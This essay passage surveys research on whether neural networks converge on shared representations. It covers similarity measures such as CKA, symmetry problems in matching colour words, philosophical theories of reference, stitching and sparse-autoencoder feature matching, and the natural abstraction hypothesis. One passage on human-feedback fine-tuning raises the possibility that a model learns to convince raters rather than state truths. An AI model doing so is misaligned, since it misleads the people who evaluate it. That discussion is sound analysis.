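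Huh and colleagues derived one arrangement of colours from how often colours occur together in the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and others from language models. All of them roughly resemble CIELAB. This fits their idea that similarity comes from co-occurrence, but the reasons for the co-occurrence may differ. Similar shades occur together in photographs almost inevitably, because nearby points often belong to the same surface, whereas words for similar colours occur together because people list and compare colours. So the resemblance needn't come from a shared model of the events behind the data.

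### GPT-3 finds south after learning where north is

In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave language models a few examples of what some words stand for, then tested the models on related words. For directions, each example was a grid of zeros with a single 1, followed by a label such as "northeast". They might give the models examples of north and east, then test them on south and west. For colours, each example paired a name with its red, green and blue values. The prompt contained the primary and secondary colours plus shades of one of them, and they tested the models on other colours.

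To rule out memorised answers, they repeated everything in rotated worlds, where for instance "north" labels the east side and all the other directions shift with it, and in scrambled worlds, where the labels are random. These are GPT-3's scores for words that were not in the prompt:

| Words | True world | Rotated worlds | Scrambled world | Guessing among the domain's words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
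| Left, right, up, down, top, bottom | 28% | 27% | 13% | 16% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% | 0% |

The scoring was lenient, since "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red". The paper's text also gives over 40% for colours, while its table gives 23%. The smaller GPT-2 models hardly did better than guessing on directions. Still, GPT-3 had clearly learned relations from text that it could apply to a new format.

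The rotated worlds are evidence about grounding as well as memorisation. GPT-3 did just as well when north was in the east. It had learned from training how the directions relate to one another, and the examples in the prompt determined which way north was.

### Six hues on a ring

A calculation shows why relations alone may not settle this. Suppose red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1. Neighbouring hues are then 1 apart, hues two steps apart are about 1.73 apart, and opposite hues are 2 apart. Now suppose the names are erased and have to be restored using only these distances.

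There are $6! = 720$ ways to attach six names to six points. Most of them get some distances wrong, but 12 get every distance right, because we can put red at any of the six points and then go round in either direction. If $\pi$ is one of these 12 rearrangements and $K$ is the similarity matrix, then

$$K_{\pi(i)\pi(j)} = K_{ij} \quad \text{for all } i, j.$$

The relations rule out 708 of the 720 possibilities, leaving 12, and red could still be any of the six points. One labelled example, say red, reduces the 12 to two. A second reduces them to one, unless it is cyan, which lies opposite red and so doesn't fix the direction. The examples in GPT-3's prompt narrowed the possibilities in the same way.

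Researchers normally supply the pairing in alignment experiments, so this problem doesn't show up. With six hues evenly spaced around a colour wheel, 12 different pairings would get a perfect CKA score, but only one of them is correct.

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a more radical objection, against Bertrand Russell's view that all we know of the physical world is its structure. Any six objects have the structure of the hue ring if we can choose the relation freely. For example, we can assign each of six coins to a corner of a hexagon and define the "distance" between two coins as the distance between their corners. Claiming that the world has a certain structure, without specifying which relations have it, therefore amounts to little more than claiming that it contains enough things. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite Newman among others when they reject the idea that structure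 is sufficient for reference, since mappings between two sets are trivial to find. This is too quick as an objection to alignment results, because the experiments fix the relations on both sides in advance, such as the distance between vectors and the perceived difference between colours, so a match can fail. However, the experimenter still decides that those relations are the ones that matter.

The best reply to the symmetry problem is that real similarity structures are irregular. If the gaps around the ring were 30, 40, 50, 60, 80 and 100 degrees, only one of the 720 assignments would preserve the distances. Words also have connections outside their own domain, such as red to blood and blue to the sky, and each can break a symmetry. The octopus can sort its photographs only if something like this is true.

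How well the reply works depends on whether the irregularities are larger than the mismatch between the models. An agreement of 62% on comparisons between colours is far too low to pick out one assignment. Schnaus and colleagues matched photographs to captions without known pairs and did much better than guessing, but their method was still far from identifying what each caption describes. Better models might close that gap, so I would not treat symmetry as proof that this is impossible.

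Even a unique structural match wouldn't be enough to make a representation about the thing it matches. A damp stain on a wall might happen to have the exact outline of Norway and of no other country. Anyone with an atlas could match the two, but the stain still wouldn't be about Norway.

### Similarity scores have no place for error

A representation can be wrong, which is how a map of Norway differs from a stain of the same shape. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply this point to the Platonic hypothesis using a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose that some internal state occurs whenever a dog is in view, and also when a horse is in view in bad light. If a state represents whatever it occurs with, this one represents "dog, or horse in bad light", so the horse case doesn't count as a mistake, although we would like to say that it is one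 and that the state represents dogs. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. The state also occurs with a certain pattern of light between the dog and the eye, and correlation alone doesn't explain why it should represent the dog rather than the light.

Similarity measures count a shared error as much as a shared success. If a vision model places a badly lit horse among the dogs, that placement is part of its similarity matrix. Its neighbour overlap with a second model rises if the second model makes the same mistake and falls if the second model places the horse correctly.

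Landau and Keren also see a practical form of the disjunction problem in the work of Gröger and colleagues, who correct similarity scores for chance because larger models offer more opportunities for accidental alignment. I think these are different problems, because even a perfect score after an ideal correction would leave open whether the models' shared state is about dogs or about dog-like patterns of pixels. Landau and Keren don't need the comparison for their main conclusion, which is that alignment is compatible with the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

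### Causes and functions

According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, most philosophical theories of how a state comes to be about something add two conditions to structure. One is a causal connection that carries information, as smoke carries information about fire. The other is a history of selection or learning that gives the state a function. For example, some neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges, and evolution selected them because they do. If such a neuron fires when there is no edge, its firing is a misrepresentation because the neuron has failed at its function.

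A theory that relies on history has trouble with Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person that a lightning strike creates by accident. Swampman has the right internal organisation but no history. Landau and Keren favour the philosopher Nicholas Shea's answer, which is that Swampman's states have no settled content at first but can acquire it as he learns from success and failure. If learning is enough to give states content, an artificial network doesn't need an evolutionary past.

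Language models might get the causal connection through people. Most of us can talk about enriched uranium without having been near it because others have passed the word on, and Coelho Mollo and Millière regard a language model as one more link in such a chain. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, describes related proposals by Mandelkern and Linzen and by Koch. On these accounts, a model's "Napoleon" refers to Napoleon because the people whose text it learned from used the name for him. The name would refer to him whatever the geometry of the model's vectors, even if the model aligned with no vision model. Rhee objects that a chain of use doesn't explain how the inherited reference guides what the model does, and looks for that explanation in the numerical relations that training produces. Geometry could then be part of how a model uses reference without establishing that reference.

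The function is harder to identify, because next-token prediction is judged by whether the token is right, not by the state of the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore point to fine-tuning with human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers partly by truthfulness. They argue that a model trained this way has the function of producing true statements, and misrepresents when it produces a false one. But raters can only reward what seems true to them, so the model's function might instead be to convince the rater. This is the disjunction problem again, and only cases in which the true answer is not the one that convinces the rater could settle it.

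### What could action add?

Action provides a standard of correctness. An agent told to fetch the red ball either brings it or doesn't, however anyone interprets the agent's vectors. Suppose its six colour words form an evenly spaced ring but are shifted by one step, so that it brings yellow for red and green for yellow. It would fail every time, even though the distances between the words are all correct. Training on success would eliminate 11 of the 12 ways of matching the words to colours that those distances allow.

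An agent's success at its tasks narrows down what its internal states represent only to the extent that the tasks vary. If every red object in training is a ball and every ball is red, the agent can succeed without distinguishing colour from shape. If a simulator always renders red as the same pixel value, success can't show whether a state represents the colour or the pixel value. The BabyAI agent, whose representations of instructions overlapped with those of language models at a coarse level, learned by copying a demonstrator's moves, so its training penalised departures from those moves and only indirectly penalised failure.

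Sharing an agent's geometry is not enough to give a language model that agent's standard of correctness. Suppose two agents learn the six evenly spaced colour words. A trainer rewards one for using the words as we do and the other for always fetching the opposite hue (cyan for "red", red for "cyan"). Rotating the colour ring by half a turn changes no distances, so both agents can have exactly the same similarity matrix for the six words, and a language model that aligns perfectly with one aligns perfectly with the other. But bringing the cyan ball for "red" is an error for the first agent and a success for the second. The language model can't inherit both standards, and the alignment score gives no reason to prefer either.

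If the hues were irregularly spaced, the two agents' matrices could differ, and a score might show which agent the language model resembles. That still wouldn't make anything in the language model count as an error about balls, because nothing in its training depended on fetching the right one. Its vector for "red" would be like the stain, which matches Norway but would not be an error if it didn't.

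That would change if someone connected the language model to the agent through a small map and trained the pair to fetch balls. The agent would then use the vector for a task, and the vector could be wrong for that task. Close alignment should make the map simple and learnable from few examples, much as GPT-3 needed examples of only some compass directions to work out the others, but the task would provide the standard of correctness.

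## What does a similarity score tell us about what a network has learned?

Interpretability researchers look inside a network for features, which are neurons or directions in the activations that respond to something recognisable, such as dog faces or JavaScript code, and for the mechanisms that compute them. The work is slow, and someone has to redo it for every new model unless models have learned much the same things. Researchers hope that a high similarity score shows that two networks share features and mechanisms, so that a tool built for one will work on the other. However, networks with similar geometry can have different features, the same features can be computed by different mechanisms, and a tool can fail to transfer even when both match.

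### What a high score guarantees

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, show that CKA measures how well simple linear readouts of two networks agree. A readout is a weighted sum of a layer's neurons, $X\mathbf{w}$, that tries to reproduce a target $\mathbf{z}$, which assigns one number to each input. The best weights maximise the match with the target minus a penalty. If the penalty applies only to the size of the weights, the best weights are proportional to $X^{\top}\mathbf{z}$, so the readout is $XX^{\top}\mathbf{z} = K\mathbf{z}$ up to a constant. The agreement between the two networks' readouts for this target is then

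$$(K\mathbf{z})\cdot(L\mathbf{z}) = \mathbf{z}^{\top}KL\,\mathbf{z}.$$

Averaging the two networks' agreement over many targets whose entries are uncorrelated and have variance 1 gives $\mathrm{tr}(KL)$, the numerator of CKA. Dividing this by the geometric mean of the two networks' agreements with themselves gives CKA.

The four-input example makes this concrete. Networks A and B both separate animals from vehicles, but their second neurons are unrelated. Take four equally likely targets, each of which labels the inputs 1 or −1:

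| Target | Readout from A | Readout from B | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and cat against car and truck | ±36 | ±36 | 5,184 |
| Dog and car against cat and truck | ±4 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog and truck against cat and car | 0 | ±4 | 0 |
| All four alike | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average agreement between the networks is 1,296, and each network's average agreement with itself is 1,312. Dividing the first by the second gives a CKA of 0.99. The score is high even though the networks agree on only one of the three ways to split the inputs into pairs, because the readouts for that split are nine times as large as the others. If we penalize the size of the output instead, the readouts become ordinary linear regressions, and the same calculation gives the mean-square version of CCA, which is 0.5 here.

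A CKA of exactly 1 therefore guarantees that every readout of this kind agrees, up to a common scale. A lower score guarantees agreement only on average over the targets. These targets are odd because their entries are uncorrelated, so the dog's label carries no information about the cat's. A researcher who cares about one property can use it as $\mathbf{z}$ instead of averaging, which Harvey and colleagues suggest for testing specific hypotheses. They also show how to calculate the agreement for the best and worst possible targets, and for A and B the worst is zero.

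Procrustes distance gives a stronger guarantee. If it is small, the average difference between the readouts must be small too, but the reverse holds only when the two similarity matrices differ along few directions. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) bounds the error of a stitched network in terms of the alignment between the two kernels. This bound lets us infer successful stitching from high alignment, but not high alignment from successful stitching.

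### Does the score track behaviour?

Two networks can give the same answers on familiar inputs and different ones on unfamiliar inputs. Ding and colleagues tested whether similarity measures pick up such differences. From each collection of networks or layers, they took the most accurate as a reference. They then checked whether those further from it, according to a measure, also differed more from it in accuracy. These are the rank correlations, where "weighted CCA" is a variant of CCA that gives more weight to directions that matter more in one of the layers:

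| What varied | Behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | Weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and starting weights of BERT | Sentiment, read from the layer | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Share of principal directions deleted, and starting weights | Sentiment, read from the layer | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Random seed in fine-tuning | Sentence pairs that mislead models relying on shared words | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
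| Random seeds in pretraining and fine-tuning | Sentence pairs with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Random seeds in pretraining and fine-tuning | Sentence pairs with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Random seed of an image network | Corrupted photographs | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

All the measures detect large differences well, such as which layer the activations come from. The third row is more surprising, because similarity computed on ordinary sentences partly predicted how models would handle the misleading ones. The scores are close to useless in the last three rows, possibly because accuracy varied less there than on the misleading sentences, where it ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. A perfect correlation was unlikely, since a similarity measure responds to every difference between two networks and each test covers only one. But none of these scores is much help in predicting whether a new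 model will fail in the same unusual situations as an old one.

### Same behaviour, different internals

The stitching experiments by Smith and colleagues show how different two networks can be and still pass a functional test. They trained one network on plain coloured squares and another on grey handwritten digits. The first half of the colour network, joined to the second half of the digit network, sorted colours with 100% accuracy, compared with the digit network's 99% on its own task. They also joined the early part of a photograph classifier to the last layer of a network that recognises birdsong. This combination correctly sorted 88% of photographs into ten classes, while the birdsong network recognised 78% of its own recordings. They could also stitch a digit network to itself so that it called every 0 a 1, every 1 a 2 and so on.

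They did not test CKA, but it has a similar problem. Suppose each digit class in a dataset has its own background colour. One network uses only the shape and another only the colour, and each maps the ten classes to ten equally distant points. Their similarity matrices are identical, so CKA is 1. On images that combine digits and colours at random, the first network groups by digit and the second by colour, and CKA drops to about 0. CKA therefore detects the difference only if the test images don't always pair each digit with the same colour.

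Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, changed how a network was organised to test whether similarity scores would change too. They trained 20 small networks to recognise handwritten digits, and another 20 with an extra objective that pushed each neuron to specialise in one digit. Both groups were about 98.5% accurate. CKA was 0.976 whether ordinary networks were compared with each other or with specialised ones, and RSA and Procrustes didn't differ significantly either. A measure of how the neurons relate to one another, rather than how the inputs do, fell from 0.96 to 0.50. The specialised networks also did slightly worse on heavily blurred digits (28% correct against 32%).

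CKA misses this partly because it is designed to ignore rotations, and a rotation can turn ten specialist neurons into ten that each respond a little to every digit. That difference matters to anyone who studies single neurons. Bertram and colleagues also found that in recordings from the mouse retina and visual cortex, a well-chosen 5% of the neurons was enough to bring the scores near their maximum, so a high score may reflect only a small part of the population.

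A network's behaviour constrains its internal representations even less than a similarity score does. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that each draw a single picture, taking a pixel's position as input and giving its colour as output. The picture shows everything the network can do, and the activations of each hidden neuron also form a picture. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing which ones would have offspring. The researchers then trained a second network of the same design by gradient descent until it drew a practically identical skull.

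In the bred network, the skull's left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and single weights control meaningful features such as how far the mouth opens. In the trained network, the symmetry appears only in the output, after 12 layers of irregular patches, and changing almost any weight distorts the face. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured and entangled representation because the network computes one regularity several times and mixes it with unrelated ones. They found the same disorder along principal directions and when they changed weights in random directions, which is evidence against the idea that rotating the neurons would reveal tidier features.

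They suspect that large models have the same problem. Their example is GPT-3, which added three pencils, two pens and four erasers correctly in all three attempts, but got three chickens, two ducks and four geese wrong every time. A few toy pictures and an anecdote about a model from 2020 can't establish that. But the skull suggests how high similarity could be misread. Two networks trained by gradient descent could be fractured in the same way, so a high score between them wouldn't show that either had learned the symmetry.

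### Which features do models share?

A score for a whole layer doesn't identify which features two networks share, so some researchers match features directly. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) matches single neurons in vision models. It runs the same images through two models and correlates every neuron in one with every neuron in the other, across all images and positions. It keeps a pair only if each neuron is among the other's five best matches. The method typically found about 50 concepts, including object parts, contours and colours, across models trained to classify images, match them with captions, fill in hidden parts or generate new ones. The paper suggests that such concepts are inherent in the natural world.

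Fifty is a small number for networks with many thousands of neurons. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, counted matches in much larger models, up to 30 billion parameters for language and 5 billion for vision. They now required each neuron to be the other's single best match. The number of matched neurons followed a power law in the total number of neurons $N$:

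$$|\mathcal{R}| = c\,N^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.5 \text{ to } 0.7.$$

When two models have ten times as many neurons, they have three to five times as many matches, so the share of neurons that match falls to between a third and a half of what it was. Untrained networks had few matches and did not show this trend.

Dravid and colleagues explain this by competition for neurons. If the importance of the $r$-th most important feature falls off as $r^{-\beta}$, the number of features important enough to get their own neuron grows as $N^{1/\beta}$. The measured exponents correspond to a $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2. The remaining features share neurons, in mixtures that differ from network to network. On this account, a shrinking fraction of matched neurons doesn't mean that models share a smaller fraction of what they have learned, because matching single neurons can't find features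 that are spread over many.

Matched neurons also respond more selectively as models grow. The researchers used one matched neuron's activations to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in several programming languages. The neuron achieved an F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrongly chosen items, of 0.98 out of 1. Another neuron that responded to JavaScript but had no match in the other model scored 0.09. This is only one favourable case, but interpretability researchers hope to find neurons that are useful in this way.

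Sparse autoencoders can find features that are spread over many neurons, because each direction in the set they learn, called a dictionary, can involve many neurons. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one dictionary for three vision models: DINOv2, SigLIP and a transformer that had learned from class labels. At each step, one randomly chosen model $i$ turns its activations into a sparse code $Z$, and a separate decoder for each model $j$ tries to reconstruct that model's activations from it:

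$$\sum_j \big\|A^{(j)} - Z D^{(j)}\big\|_F, \qquad Z = \mathrm{encode}_i\big(A^{(i)}\big).$$

To check whether the same features appear without joint training, they also trained an ordinary dictionary for each model. They paired each dictionary's directions one to one with those of the shared dictionary and counted a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match. 38% of the features matched for the label-trained transformer, 26% for DINOv2 and 23% for SigLIP, compared with none for random directions.

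Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that joint training uncovers features that separate training misses. But different random starting weights could also explain why features failed to match. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) point out in *SharedSAE* that two dictionaries for the same model disagree on most features if they start from different random weights. Without a same-model comparison, the unmatched features are weak evidence about the vision models. Thasarathan and colleagues also report that widely shared features matter more for reconstruction, with a correlation of 0.63, but part of this correlation is expected because a feature that fires often will score higher on both measures.

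Training a shared dictionary jointly on several models also introduces a bias, because it favors features that serve every model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) notes that a standard shared dictionary almost never contains features that contribute to only one model, so it reserves part of the dictionary for each model. Finding a good shared dictionary is therefore not enough to determine how much two models have in common.

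Ognev and colleagues went further in testing whether the sharing is real. They trained a single dictionary for four language models from different families, each with about a billion parameters. In half of the training steps, they used only one model to select the features for all four, so they could later test whether each model on its own leads to the same features. The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate dictionaries did. When features were selected independently for each model, the activations of a shared feature correlated 1.8 times as strongly between models as the activations of features that were trained separately and then matched. When all four models were used together to select the features, one model's code explained about 75% of the variance in another's activations, compared with 80% in its own.

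The researchers also wrote a single description for each feature and tested it on all four models. These descriptions worked about as well as those for separate dictionaries, though only among features whose descriptions had already passed a clarity threshold. New models can be added without changing the dictionary or its descriptions, which would save a lot of labelling. The researchers claim only that a shared dictionary is possible for the four models they tested, all of which are text models.

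CLIP and similar models give a picture and its caption similar vectors, but *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) and *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) both report that ordinary sparse autoencoders tend to learn separate features for images and text in these models. A photograph of a zebra and the words "a zebra in the savannah" may then have no active feature in common. The autoencoders seem to be the cause, because *From Flat to Hierarchical* describes another extraction method that starts with modality-specific features and then arrives at shared features for "zebra". A failure to find common features is therefore weak evidence that there are none. Similar geometry doesn't require common features either, because image and text codes could use different features and still give every input the same neighbours.

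### Translation without pairs, and moving a probe

If two models had nearly the same geometry, it should be possible to translate between them without a single example of matching inputs. *Back into Plato's Cave* cites work from 2025 by Jha and colleagues that translates embeddings in this way, using cycle consistency. Such a method trains a map $F$ from the first space to the second and a map $G$ back, so that a round trip returns each vector to where it started:

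$$G(F(\mathbf{x})) \approx \mathbf{x}, \qquad F(G(\mathbf{y})) \approx \mathbf{y}.$$

Recovering the original vectors after translating them into another space and back doesn't show that the two spaces share a geometry, since any invertible map and its inverse would do this. The translated vectors must also be distributed like real vectors in the target space. Even then, the map is uniquely determined only if that distribution has no symmetries. A ring of evenly spaced hues, for example, can be rotated onto itself so that each hue is matched to the wrong one. Successful translation without known pairs is therefore much better evidence of shared geometry than a good map fitted to known pairs.

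Blind matching is the same problem with a fixed list of items. Given the similarity matrix $K$ of some images and the matrix $L$ of their shuffled labels or captions, one version of the task is to look for the order $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}\,L_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}.$$

One hundred items can be ordered in about $10^{158}$ ways, so finding the right order by luck is practically impossible. Schnaus and colleagues tried blind matching in 2025 on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, which have 100 classes each. *Back into Plato's Cave* objects that results from such restricted settings don't scale to real collections of images and text. Distinguishing 100 classes relies on differences between categories, where vision and language models agree most.

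In practice, a researcher is more likely to want to move a probe, a small classifier that reads one property from the activations, such as whether a statement is true. Suppose a linear map $T$ turns model B's activations $Y$ into approximations of model A's. A probe with weights $\mathbf{w}$ that someone trained on A then becomes a probe for B with weights $T\mathbf{w}$, because

$$(YT)\mathbf{w} = Y(T\mathbf{w}).$$

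Whether a probe transfers depends on whether $T$ preserves the direction that the probe uses. In the four-input example, the best linear map from B to A captures 90% of A's variance, reproducing A's first neuron exactly and its second not at all. A probe for animals would transfer perfectly, but a probe for A's second neuron would output zero for every input. Similarly, the 75% that Ognev and colleagues measured between language models does not show whether a particular probe would transfer.

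The researcher should also fit the map without labels for the property. The stitches that turned coloured squares into digits worked because they were trained on labels, which let them send each colour to whichever digit the experimenters chose. A map trained to make a probe succeed could do the same. A 2026 result by Gupta and colleagues is more promising for transfer. They found that a rotation or reflection can map between independently trained image-text models. Such a map doesn't shrink any direction, so it can't discard a feature just because its variance is low. But those models all learned with contrastive objectives, which makes them easier to align than a language model and a vision model trained without captions.

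### The natural abstraction hypothesis

AI alignment researchers, who want AI systems to pursue what people intend, have their own version of the convergence idea. John Wentworth set it out in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). It starts from the observation that most details of a system make no difference far away from it. A litre of air contains more than $10^{22}$ molecules, but for most purposes someone outside the container needs to know only a few quantities, such as its temperature and pressure. A summary $f(X)$ of a system $X$ is sufficient in this sense if

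$$P(\text{distant things} \mid X) = P(\text{distant things} \mid f(X)).$$

The hypothesis is that the world contains many such compact summaries, that everyday human concepts like "tree" largely correspond to them, and that many different learning systems will learn the same ones. If this is true, an AI system may already have a feature close to the human concept of honesty, which would make the system easier to inspect and steer.

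The Platonic hypothesis, at least in its idealised form, predicts that networks will have matching distances between inputs, while the natural abstractions hypothesis requires only matching summaries. Two networks could both have a feature for dogs but give it very different variances, which would lower CKA without counting against natural abstractions. A high CKA is also only weak support for natural abstractions, because a network that relies on colour and one that relies on shape can have the same similarity matrix.

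The evidence on features is more relevant. Matched neurons appear in models with very different training objectives, as the hypothesis predicts, and in larger language models they increasingly respond to specialised material such as code and mathematics. But we can't tell from these matches, or from similarity scores, whether the models have learned the structure of the world or the structure that people put into the data. Keeping only features with clear descriptions makes this harder, because it could exclude any concept that the models share and people lack.

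Some results count against a strong version of the hypothesis. Thasarathan and colleagues found features for converging perspective lines that fired only in DINOv2, so what a network abstracts depends partly on how it learned. The trained skull network produces a nearly symmetric picture without an internal summary of the symmetry. A defender could reply that training pushes a network toward compact summaries much more strongly when it must predict many things than when it only has to draw one picture. This is plausible, but it means that small networks, the only ones researchers can inspect completely, are poor tests of the hypothesis.

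Average agreement across features matters less for steering an AI system than agreement on a few particular concepts. A shared dictionary could explain nearly all the variance and still misrepresent honesty. The fixed-target comparison by Harvey and colleagues offers a more direct check. Researchers could label a set of statements as honest or dishonest, fit a readout to each model, and compare the readouts on cases where the usual signs of honesty are misleading, such as a true statement meant to deceive.
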